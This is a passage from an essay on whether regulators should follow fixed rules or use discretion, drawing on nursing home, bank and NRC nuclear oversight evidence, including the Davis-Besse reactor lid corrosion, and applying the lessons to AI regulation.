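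Lawyers usually assume that rules give up some accuracy in exchange for certainty. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates this with two US Supreme Court justices who disagreed about drivers at railroad crossings. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the duty of care was clear enough to turn into a simple rule to stop and look. Benjamin Cardozo replied with situations in which stopping to look would be unwise. Holmes could have answered that drivers can predict the effect of a rule, but not what a jury will find reasonable. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) generally favors precise agency rules, and once urged the stock market regulator to put its legal interpretations and policies into rules as far as feasible.

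The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputes part of this assumption. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), he argued that principles give more certainty than rules when an activity is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money. He thinks rules work better than standards when the activity is simple and stable and doesn't involve "huge economic interests", according to Slaw's *Standards, Rules, and Law's Quest for Certainty* (2021).

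Tax law shows how this could happen. A company's lawyers design a transaction that the existing rules don't cover, and the legislature writes a new rule to cover it. The lawyers then find a gap between the new rule and the old ones. After enough rounds, nobody can be sure what the law requires, even though each rule looks precise. A principle against arrangements whose only purpose is to avoid tax leaves fewer gaps for the lawyers to exploit. Braithwaite preferred a binding principle combined with non-binding rules that explain how it normally applies.

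Some evidence suggests that vague language can produce consistent decisions. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including respect for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) write in *The Politics of Legalism* that these standards embarrassed them when they began their research. Neither they nor the American regulators they spoke to believed that inspectors could apply such wording consistently.

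An experienced nurse visited each of 50 homes while a government team of two or three inspectors was making its normal visit. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, and could not discuss the standards before giving their ratings. On the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. Their total scores for each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 afterward, where 1 is perfect consistency.

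On average the homes met only 18 of the 31 standards, and the raters agreed about failures as readily as about successes, so easy cases don't explain the result. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that the Australian ratings were much more reliable than American ones because the standards were broad and inspectors concentrated on residents. But the 50 homes were in only two states, inspectors from the same state rated each home, and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states. The inspectors could also have agreed on ratings that were wrong.

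This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Braithwaite makes about complex, lucrative industries. The inspectors visited many similar homes and could develop a shared understanding of the words. Diver noted that "unreasonable risk" would be as clear as an age limit if all pilots took it to mean "older than 60". In Korobkin's terms, a standard with such a settled meaning has become a rule. AI regulators have far fewer cases to help them develop such a shared understanding. Before it spends heavily on training, an AI company also wants to know what officials will decide, not just whether two officials would agree afterward.

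The usual view has its own difficulty with AI, because a precise capability threshold would remove only part of a developer's uncertainty. Muchmore, in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them. He thinks people worry too much about the first. A developer can know exactly which test result would delay its model but not know, before training, what the result will be.

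Experience outside AI suggests combining rules and goals. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* finds that people regard goals as better suited to fast-moving and innovative sectors, but that pure versions of either approach are rare. Braithwaite's argument seems more persuasive for triggers than for responses. A developer can restructure its training to stay under a compute threshold or prepare a model for a known test. It has much less room to evade a rule that fixes what happens after officials find a model dangerous. A broad trigger with a fixed response, like the mine inspector's "imminent danger", would make the consequences predictable, but only if officials were willing to declare that the trigger had been met.

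### Threats that a regulator won't want to carry out

So far the comparison has assumed that a regulator will use discretion well. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why even a well-meaning government can do badly when it has discretion. Their paper was mainly about economic policy, but one of their examples was housing on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the money. People can foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams.

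A government can make the best available decision at each stage and still end up with an outcome it didn't want. A threat deters only if people expect the government to carry it out, and they won't expect that if carrying it out will look like a mistake when the time comes. For example, a government that could bind itself never to build dams would rarely have to decide whether to protect houses on a flood plain, because few people would build there.

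An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can save $20 million by skipping a required safety test. Releasing the untested model would cause $30 million of expected harm to the public. Blocking it until the developer can test it would cost the public $50 million, because hospitals and businesses would have to wait for a useful product. Once the model is finished, the regulator's best option is to allow its release. The developer knows this and skips the test, and the public bears $30 million of expected harm each time.

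If the law instead forces the regulator to block untested models, the developer stands to lose much more than $20 million by skipping the test, so it does the test. Some companies will still fail to test by accident. If this happens with 5% of models, the fixed response costs the public an average of $2.5 million per model, far below the $30 million under discretion, assuming that tested models do no such harm. Discretion would be cheaper only if more than 60% of models broke the requirement despite the threat.

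Commitment matters most for severe responses, because a regulator has little reason to back out of an extra inspection but may have excellent reasons not to block a finished product that millions of people want. Yet Diver's reasoning suggested leaving severe responses open, because the right one varies so much between cases. The two arguments conflict over the decisions that matter most in AI, and neither is stronger in general. A legislature has to judge whether it is more worried about a response that doesn't fit the case or a threat that the regulator won't carry out.

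The commitment also has to be hard to escape. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that people can see when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. A table that an agency can rewrite by itself, like the action matrix, is a fairly weak commitment by this measure. But slow amendment is a problem for AI, because a rule may need updating every year. A legislature could let the agency revise its triggers for future models but forbid it to change the response to a trigger that a company has already crossed.

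Reputation can partly substitute for a binding rule. A regulator that deals with the same five companies for years knows that if it excuses one, the other four will notice, so it has a reason to carry out an unpleasant threat even when no law requires it. Reputation is probably not enough on its own, since bank regulators also deal with the same firms repeatedly and have still often shown forbearance.

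### A biased official or an imperfect measurement

A simple model shows how the quality of a measurement affects the choice between a fixed response and discretion. In the model, a regulator's response is a point on a scale of strength that runs from a polite question to a ban. Each case has a right response, and these right responses vary around a known average with variance *s²*, which is their average squared distance from that average. The model treats society's loss in each case as the squared distance between the right response and the actual one, so an error of two points is four times as bad as an error of one.

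An official with discretion sees the right response in each case, but prefers one that is *b* points away. For example, an official who doesn't want to hurt a successful national company might always be a little too lenient. The loss from discretion is then *b²* in every case.

An unconditional rule requires the same response every time. The best it can do is require the average one, which loses *s²*.

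A rule can also tie the response to a metric, such as a test score. Suppose the metric equals the right response plus a random error with variance *e²*. The rule shouldn't take a noisy reading at face value, so it gives the reading a weight *w* and the known average a weight of 1 − *w*. Its loss is

*(1 − w)²s² + w²e²*

The first term is the loss from ignoring part of the real difference between cases, and the second is the loss from acting on measurement error. The total is smallest when *w = s²/(s² + e²)*. Putting that weight into the formula gives a loss of

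*s²e²/(s² + e²)*

Now let *s²* be 9 and *b²* be 4, so that the right response typically differs from the average by three points and the official is always two points too lenient. The rule gives the reading a weight of 0.9 if the metric is good (*e²* = 1) and 0.5 if it is poor (*e²* = 9).

| | Loss with a good metric (e² = 1) | Loss with a poor metric (e² = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 4 | 4 |
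| Same response in every case | 9 | 9 |
| Response tied to the metric | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The rule does much better than the biased official with the good metric and slightly worse with the poor one. The rule and the official do equally well when *e²* is 7.2, which means that true differences between cases account for five-ninths of the variation in the readings and error accounts for the rest. If the official were more biased, the rule could do better than discretion with a less accurate metric. If *b²* were more than 9, even the unconditional rule would do better than discretion.

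Nobody has measured these quantities for AI regulators, so the model can't settle the question for them. It also makes some generous assumptions about both sides:

- **The official never misreads a case.** If the official also makes random errors with variance *d²*, discretion loses *b² + d²*. In the example, a *d²* of only 0.5 is enough to bring discretion level with the rule based on the poor metric. An AI regulator that relies on companies for its information could easily do worse than that.
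- **Companies don't manipulate the metric.** Once a test decides how a regulator treats a model, developers have a reason to train for the test. The readings may then look best for the models that need the most attention. A regulator that estimated *e²* from older models would trust the test too much.
- **The metric doesn't age.** A test that works well for this year's models may work badly for the next generation, and the regulator may not notice the change for some time.
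- **Excessive and insufficient responses are equally bad.** In practice, officials can lift an unnecessary delay, but they can't reverse the release of a model's weights.

The model also leaves out drafting costs, which would count against the rule in a field with few cases, and deterrence, which would usually favour it.

### Why economists often recommend limited discretion

A legislature can limit a regulator's discretion without fixing its response in advance. Economists who study delegation, beginning with Bengt Holmström in the 1970s, ask which options a principal (here, the legislature) should leave open to a better-informed but biased agent (the regulator). They often find that the principal should let the agent choose anything within a range, with limits that rule out the choices the agent's bias is most likely to distort.

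For an official who tends to be too lenient, the useful limit is a minimum response, set by the metric, that the official may exceed. This works because an official known to be lenient who wants a stronger response than the metric suggests has probably seen something alarming that the metric doesn't capture. When the same official wants a weaker response, the legislature can't tell whether the reason is good information or the usual leniency.

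The earlier example shows how much this can help if the right responses and the measurement errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With the poor metric, the best minimum is about 1.2 points below the response the rule would fix, and it constrains the official in about 64% of cases. The average loss falls to 2.7, compared with 4 under full discretion and 4.5 under the rule. With the good metric, the best minimum almost matches the rule's response, and the official goes above it in only about 2% of cases. The average loss is 0.87, barely below the rule's 0.9.

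The official's freedom should therefore depend on both the metric and the bias. Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe reached a similar conclusion about central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005). In their model, society does best by capping inflation and letting the bank choose freely below the cap. The bank should get less freedom as its temptation to inflate grows relative to the value of what it alone knows about the economy.

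A minimum response protects the public only if the legislature is right about which way officials are biased. An official who fears blame for a disaster may be too harsh, and would need a maximum instead. If some officials are too lenient and others too harsh, the legislature may need both limits, and the range between them could become so narrow that it is close to a fixed rule. A minimum also doesn't make a lenient official act when a dangerous model passes its tests, though it leaves a more careful official free to do so.

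Column 4 of the action matrix comes close to this design. It requires at least an inspection and allows measures up to a shutdown order. The minimum is not absolute, because deviations are possible.

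## Do fixed rules reduce arbitrary, political and captured decisions?

Fixed rules are most useful when officials are biased or inconsistent. Outsiders can rarely measure either problem, because nobody records what the right decision would have been. Researchers have instead compared officials who apply the same instructions to similar cases, and checked whether politically active companies get easier treatment. Their work on nuclear plants and banks gives good reason to worry about discretion, but it is weaker evidence that fixed rules would solve the problem.

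### Four regional offices, one manual

The NRC's four regional offices run its inspections using the same manual and action matrix. In GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), Congress's auditors compared the offices' records from 2000 to 2012. They separated minor findings, which get limited review, from serious ones, which NRC officials examine more closely. Minor findings, such as poor upkeep of an electrical transformer, made up 98% of the total, according to CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*.

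The table below gives GAO's figures for minor findings, as reprinted in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2014* (2015), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

| Region | Reactors | Minor findings | Findings per reactor | Findings per 1,000 inspection hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 | 4.5 |
| Southeast | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 | 3.5 |
| Midwest | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 | 6.2 |
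| West | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 | 8.1 |

Reactors in the West had 2.7 times as many minor findings per reactor as those in the Southeast. The West had the most findings despite having the fewest inspection hours, which counts against NRC officials' suggestion that inspection time might explain the gap. Shared ownership may explain some of it, because plants in the Southeast more often belong to companies that own several, and those companies may have more resources for maintenance.

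Serious findings varied less between regions. If 2% of all findings were serious, there were only about 220, or roughly two per reactor in 13 years. Even so, a regional gap as wide as the one for minor findings would have been hard to miss.

Part of the gap in minor findings comes from differences in how offices kept records. When inspectors found eight examples of the same violation, some offices recorded one violation and others recorded eight, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Some offices also counted only the hours inspectors spent examining equipment or records, while others included preparation and report writing.

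A later NRC exercise avoided these problems. Headquarters asked all four regional offices to assess the same findings, and the Northeast and Southeast rated them as less severe than the Midwest and West did. Because the facts were identical, differences between plants can't explain the result. In the NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015), a senior official confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. Staff found no connection between the differences and inspectors' experience. The agency already knew that its regions differed, and in 2009 the four offices had begun examining how each identified and assessed findings. But its annual reviews of the oversight process concentrated on serious issues, so the inconsistencies lasted longer than they might have.

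GAO's comparison fits the idea that central review makes decisions more consistent, which is the explanation the NRC gave. But the serious findings went through more review and also had to meet fixed thresholds based on calculated risk, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Serious problems may also be easier to recognize, which could make decisions about them more consistent.

The inconsistency probably had little effect on the action matrix, because Green findings don't move a plant into a higher column. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that one region might rate a problem Green while another rated it White or Yellow, which would matter much more. But the NRC had designed its exercise around findings of very low significance, so the results are weak evidence for that claim.

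The regional gap peaked in 2013 and then narrowed, partly because the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). King, the head of the NRC's staff, still described the questions that inspectors use to screen out minor issues as open to subjective interpretation. The training happened only once, and its effect has faded as inspectors have left. Like the Australian nursing home inspectors, NRC staff could agree on vague words once they shared an understanding of them, but the agency has to keep renewing that understanding.

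### Political spending and inspections

Regional offices can differ without anyone meaning to favor a company. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, looked for political influence on the NRC by comparing its inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies.

In this theory, a company's political spending can weaken oversight even if it buys no favors. When an agency acts against a company, the company can accept the decision or fight it through politicians. The agency wants to avoid a fight but can't be sure which companies will start one. Heavy political spending shows that a company is willing to fight, so the agency monitors it less. The company expects less attention and so complies less.

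Gordon and Hafer used a formal model to predict that large donors would comply less than small ones and yet receive less monitoring, and they found strong evidence for this. They also predicted that companies with publicly visible problems would cut their political spending, but the evidence for this was more qualified.

If this is right, political influence may not be detectable in any single decision. An inspector who skips an optional visit doesn't have to explain why, and may never have heard from the company. But companies choose how much to spend on politics, so it is difficult to rule out that other differences between large and small donors explain the result.

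The action matrix leaves less room for this kind of leniency than a system in which managers decide how much to inspect. Every plant gets at least the baseline inspections, and a plant with a White input gets a follow-up whoever owns it. But the study did not test the matrix, and an inspector wary of a powerful company could still decide that a problem is too minor to record. If the second prediction is right and visible problems make political spending less useful to a company, publishing each plant's ratings could also reduce the company's influence, even without a fixed response.

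### Two examiners for the same bank

The best-designed of these studies is about banks. Many US banks have a state charter and answer to both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork led the two regulators to take turns examining each bank. A state examiner visits, a federal examiner visits 12 or 18 months later, and then the state examiner returns.

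Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation as a natural experiment. Neither the bank nor the examiner picks whose turn it is, so federal examiners shouldn't systematically arrive when banks are in worse condition. Simply comparing banks under different regulators would be misleading, because a bank can choose its regulator by changing its charter.

Both kinds of examiner use the same rating scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They score a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk, and then give an overall rating. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches.

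Agarwal and colleagues examined bank ratings from 1996 to 2010. If federal and state examiners had applied the scale in the same way, each group would have made about half of the downgrades. Federal examiners made 62% of them, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and improved after a state one.

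The gap appeared in all six components but was largest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. This suggests that measurable criteria reduce disagreement without eliminating it. A bank's capital is a reported number, but the scores for capital still differed because examiners had to judge whether it was adequate.

Banks also behaved differently under the two regulators. After federal examinations, they reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits. Some began adjusting their accounts before the federal examiners arrived, which would have narrowed the measured gap between the two sets of ratings.

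State examiners' leniency had more to do with the local economy than with corruption. Examiners were more lenient when local conditions were bad, and unemployment was the strongest explanation that Agarwal and colleagues tested. States with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of getting jobs there.

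An official can be biased for an understandable reason. An examiner who downgrades a bank during a recession may reduce lending in a town that needs it, while the benefit of preventing a failure comes later and goes partly to people elsewhere. A rule set in advance by Congress would stop the examiner from making that trade-off case by case, which is one argument for the mandatory steps in US banking law.

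The leniency seems to have done harm. States with a larger gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and a larger share of their banks could not repay the government aid they received during the 2008 financial crisis. A weak state economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures. But the gap for an individual bank also predicted whether that bank would later fail, which makes it more likely that lenient examiners were missing or excusing real problems. In 2013 the researchers wrote that inconsistent supervision harms the effectiveness of regulation, but the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that it may.

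Federal and state examiners applied the same rule but had different incentives, so a government could reduce this bias by changing who makes the decision as well as by setting the response in advance. For example, before the rotation began, both regulators oversaw each bank all the time, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was tougher then. Their study covers only banks that began with a rating of 1 or 2, and mostly small ones, so it can't show how examiners treat a giant bank close to collapse.

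### Pressure on the people who write the rules

A company that can't influence how officials apply a rule still has a reason to influence what the rule says. The nuclear industry supplied the basic design of the NRC's action matrix in 1998, and critics told ProPublica that the industry also exerts influence by contributing to the guides on how to follow the agency's rules.

In 2018 the industry asked the NRC to soften its treatment of White inputs. For an operator, the extra inspection and meeting that follow a single White input are a lot of work for a modest fault. The NRC's staff agreed with part of the request. Opponents objected that White findings can reveal a decline while it is still fairly easy to reverse.

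The staff also proposed shorter and less frequent inspections. An Associated Press story quoted in Political Wire's *Nuclear Commission Considers Fewer Inspections* (2019) described this as a cost-cutting measure that the industry promoted and opponents considered a threat to public safety. The NRC withdrew the proposal on White inputs in 2021.

So the industry did shift its pressure to the writing of the rule, where it was much easier to see. The industry had to ask for a change that would apply to every plant, and its opponents had time to respond. Under the Watch List, an operator could have sought leniency for one plant from officials who met in private. One dispute doesn't show that public industry pressure usually fails, and the next attempt to reduce oversight went much further.

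### The 2026 cut in inspections

On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved the largest change to the oversight process since it began. Together with changes from 2025 and proposals for security inspections, it would cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, from about 2,012 a year at a typical site with two reactors to roughly 1,250.

According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners decided to hold a team inspection of plant engineering every three years instead of every year. The team that checks how operators find and fix their own problems will also visit every three years, with two fewer members. Two resident inspectors will stay at each site and take over some of the regional teams' work.

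The case for the cut is that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has barely changed. Baseline hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000. Over the same period, King reported much larger improvements in safety:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Events or equipment problems that could have been steps toward a severe accident | About 60% fewer a year over 25 years |
| Rapid reactor shutdowns | About half as many a year since 2020 as in the first five years |
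| White, Yellow and Red findings | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
| White, Yellow and Red performance indicators | 86% fewer a year in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |

Some reactors closed during these years, but the results are essentially the same per reactor. King credited better maintenance and changes to the plants, among other things. The NRC also found that several kinds of inspection used a lot of staff time and turned up very little. If those hours bring almost no safety benefit, cutting them saves operators money and lets the NRC use its inspectors elsewhere.

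Some of the measures are more convincing than others. The count of rapid shutdowns is hard to dispute because counting them takes no judgment. It rose slightly toward the end of the period. The count of serious findings is less reliable because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds. King gave less weight to Green findings because their number depended partly on how inspectors interpreted the guidance.

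Critics can also point out that the improvement happened under the inspections the NRC is now cutting. Plants may no longer need so much inspection, or they may have improved partly because they expected to be inspected. King acknowledged that the data can't show exactly how many hours the NRC needs. The data support some reduction but don't establish that 38% is the right amount.

Cutting inspections can weaken the action matrix even if its columns stay the same. Inspectors who spend less time at a plant may find fewer of the problems that the matrix counts. The plant would then get a better rating, which could be used to justify further cuts. The shutdown data provide a partial check on this, because they don't depend on how thoroughly inspectors look.

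Both sides can cite the process that led to the cut. In the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan 2024 law, Congress had asked the NRC to improve its inspections. In May 2025, President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, directing the agency to revise its oversight process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. The NRC staff had originally planned to develop better performance indicators before reconsidering inspections. After industry representatives said in meetings that new indicators weren't needed, the staff concentrated on inspections instead.

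The staff also held public meetings and surveyed its own inspectors. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the new way of screening minor issues, but the NRC did not publish the objection. None of this proves that the industry captured the decision, because a regulator acting purely in the public interest might have listened to the same companies and reached the same conclusion. Outsiders could judge more easily whether capture occurred if they could read the objection.

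In September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked for all the formal staff dissents and for the measures by which the NRC would judge the results of its reforms. Executive Order 14300 had set off 27 rulemakings covering 47 regulations. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Murray and Kaptur said they supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of its reforms.

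They also asked what "performance thresholds" would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. The commissioners had said only that the staff could readjust inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance", and that they expected a broad assessment by December 2028. The NRC has a table for deciding when a single plant needs more inspection, but it has not said when it would increase inspections across the whole industry.

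### What protects a rule from the politicians above the regulator?

An agency's rules are less stable when the agency isn't free to keep them. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an independent commission, under a law that lets the president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had done so without cause.

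The courts now give members of independent agencies less protection from being fired than they once did. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. In May 2025 the Court let President Trump keep two officials from other independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. That December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the government asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. A commissioner who could be fired over a vote has a strong reason to vote as the president wishes, however precise the agency's rules are.

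Presidents can also influence the rules directly. February 2025's Executive Order 14215 requires independent agencies to submit their regulatory actions to the White House for review. According to the NRC, Executive Order 14300 required it to work with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, on its new regulations. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose the changes and 18 months to finish them.

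Supporters of presidential control reasonably argue that voters elect the president but not the commissioners, and that White House review is meant to make agencies more accountable and the application of federal law more consistent. An independent regulator can also be captured, and a president may be best placed to correct it. But the value of a predetermined escalation rule depends on people expecting it to last. If each new president can have it rewritten, a company facing an unwelcome response may do better to wait for the next election than to fix the problem.

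Congress can make a rule harder to change by writing it into a statute, as it did with some of the mandatory steps for weak banks. A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, but officials who answer to the president may still take the measurements, decide how many inspectors to send and choose whether to enforce the law. A statute could reduce the risk that they use these powers to weaken the rule by requiring the agency to publish its measurements and by letting outsiders sue if it fails to act. Such lawsuits would give the courts more power, and judges may know little about the technology.

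### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic shows how much can depend on a broad discretionary power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

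Two courts then reached conflicting results on parallel designations that the government had made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

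The government argues that the military must be able to rely on its suppliers, and that a company that can change how a model behaves and objects to some military uses might interfere with a system at a critical moment. On this view, officials need a broad power because they can't list every such danger in advance. But officials could also use a power this broad to punish a company for disagreeing with the government. Anthropic's ability to influence its models is also not unusual, since other developers train and update theirs too.

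A rule with published criteria would have made the dispute easier to resolve. If the criteria had covered any supplier that could alter a model after delivery, for example, a court could have asked whether Anthropic met them and whether the Pentagon had treated Anthropic's competitors the same way. But officials could have written criteria that only Anthropic met, or that missed a danger nobody had foreseen.

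The designation was a decision about military suppliers. A safety regulator would have different powers and aims, but it would deal with the same companies. A developer that had recently fought one part of the government might reasonably wonder whether another part would judge its next model on the evidence. A fixed response to a published test result would offer some reassurance, as long as officials could not choose a different test for companies they disliked.

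## What happens when fixed triggers miss the real danger?

A published table can stop officials from treating similar companies differently, but only for problems the table covers. In March 2002, less than two years after the NRC adopted the action matrix, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had given the plant only Green ratings under the new system. Bank regulators have had similar trouble with a law that ties their response to a bank's capital, because capital often falls only after it is too late to save the bank.

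### Acid on the reactor lid

Davis-Besse's reactor sits in a steel vessel filled with hot water under high pressure. The water cools the fuel and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. An 80-ton lid closes the top of the vessel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, and most hold the control rods that slow or stop the reaction.

Three nozzles cracked, and water began to leak. Leaking water usually turns to steam and leaves a dry powder that does little harm. If it stays liquid, the boric acid in it can eat through carbon steel at up to four inches a year. When the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid off the lid, it found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held in the water there, and it had started to bulge and crack.

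If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed too, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way. GAO, which investigated the NRC's role in 2004, called the incident the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

The NRC did limit each plant's leaks from unidentified sources to 1 gallon of water a minute. It had set that limit in 1973 using the best technology of the time, and Davis-Besse stayed below it throughout.

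| | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| NRC limit for unidentified leaks | 1 |
| Davis-Besse, 1995 to mid-1998 | About 0.06 or less |
| Davis-Besse, from mid-1998 | Up to 0.8 |
| Davis-Besse, after a repair in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Later estimate for the nozzle beside the cavity | 0.025 |

Most of the increase in leakage in 1998 came from a faulty valve, which hid the smaller leak in the lid. FirstEnergy fixed the valve in 1999, and the NRC concluded that the repair had worked. But the plant was still losing up to four times as much water as before. The leak that caused the cavity was one-fortieth of the limit.

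A trigger based on change, such as a doubling of the leak rate, might have alerted the NRC. It would probably also have caused false alarms, because operators calculated the rate indirectly and their estimates could swing between positive and negative from day to day.

The NRC also had a much stricter rule. It banned any leak from the pressure boundary, which includes the lid, and required an operator that found one to shut down within 36 hours. But this escalation rule took effect only once somebody had found the leak.

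### What the inspectors saw

The signs of a leak were easy to see but harder to interpret. Boric acid kept settling in the equipment that cools the air around the reactor. FirstEnergy seldom had to clean this equipment before 1998, but cleaned it 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times in four years. The filters also collected rust, a sign that carbon steel was corroding somewhere.

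The NRC's resident inspectors knew about all of this. In its 1999 reports, the agency called the clogged filters a "distraction to plant personnel". A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but said he wouldn't have considered the condition significant and would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded that it had cleaned it, but it hadn't.

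In April 2000 the new oversight process limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Because the leak rate was below the limit, the reports stopped mentioning the leak, the acid and the rust. The threshold therefore affected what the NRC wrote down as well as how it responded, so a specialist elsewhere in the agency who might have recognized the pattern was less likely to hear about it. The NRC also dropped its rarely used procedure for inspecting plants' programs against acid corrosion.

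The plant's good reputation also reduced the oversight it received. The regional office was sending inspectors to plants with known problems, and it left the job of senior engineer for Davis-Besse vacant for long periods. Any system that directs attention according to past ratings has this weakness, because a plant with a hidden problem gets less of the inspection that might reveal it.

The action matrix was only partly to blame. The corrosion went undetected for at least four years, so it began under the old system, in which officials had far more discretion. Those officials also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and they didn't follow up on the acid and rust described in their own reports.

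### The NRC lets the plant keep running

The NRC had one more chance to catch the problem. In the spring of 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which can make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refueling anyway.

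The NRC had good reason to think Davis-Besse was leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed Davis-Besse probably did too. Such a leak would have violated the ban on leaks from the pressure boundary. But officials decided they needed direct proof to order a shutdown on those grounds, and they couldn't get proof without shutting the plant down. An AI regulator could face the same problem if it had to prove a model was dangerous before it could order the tests that would show whether it was.

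Officials instead drafted a shutdown order on the grounds that a hazardous condition might exist. The NRC had no guidance for such an order, so they borrowed five safety principles from its guidance on changes to a plant's license. In September the staff concluded that the plant met only one of them. In late November, after the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order was on its way to the commissioners, the company offered to:

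- shut down by February 16, 2002;
- run the reactor at a slightly lower temperature;
- assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke.

The NRC accepted within days and abandoned the order. One of its officials called the company's measures "window dressing". The NRC later learned that the operator would have had other duties.

Some officials relied on a calculation of the risk. The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break and let the water escape, and a 1 in 370 chance that this would damage the core:

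*1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year*

The license guidance generally ruled out changes that would add a risk of 1 in 100,000 or more per year, and the estimate was over five times that limit. For the seven extra weeks alone, the NRC put the added risk at 1 in 200,000, ten times the level suggested by its guidance on relaxing a plant's technical requirements. Officials replied that the situation was temporary and that the NRC had accepted much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants found that the true risk was higher than the estimate, mainly because the NRC had ignored corrosion.

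Discretion also failed at Davis-Besse, where a fixed rule would have led to a better decision. If the NRC had treated its own numerical limits as binding, it would have refused the delay, even using an estimate that left out the main danger.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this. GAO couldn't settle the question, because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings and didn't give the company its reasoning until a year later. The delay probably made little difference to the size of the cavity, which had been growing for years. The shutdown lasted two years and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including replacement electricity.

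GAO recommended that the NRC develop specific guidance for shutdown decisions and a way to spot decline at a plant earlier, for example by looking at its safety culture, the priority that managers and workers give to safety. The NRC disagreed with both, saying that its guidance was sufficient and that getting involved in how companies run their plants would turn a regulator into a manager. It also pointed out that it has to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information.

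### Twenty-three departures from the matrix

When officials think the action matrix has missed something, they can ask the NRC's top staff official to approve a deviation. The NRC's public web page *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 deviations between August 2002 and February 2015. They were rare, given that the NRC applied the matrix roughly 6,000 times in the matrix's first 15 years. Seventeen increased oversight, and six reduced or held back the prescribed response.

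| Main reason for more oversight | Entries | Plants |
|---|---|---|
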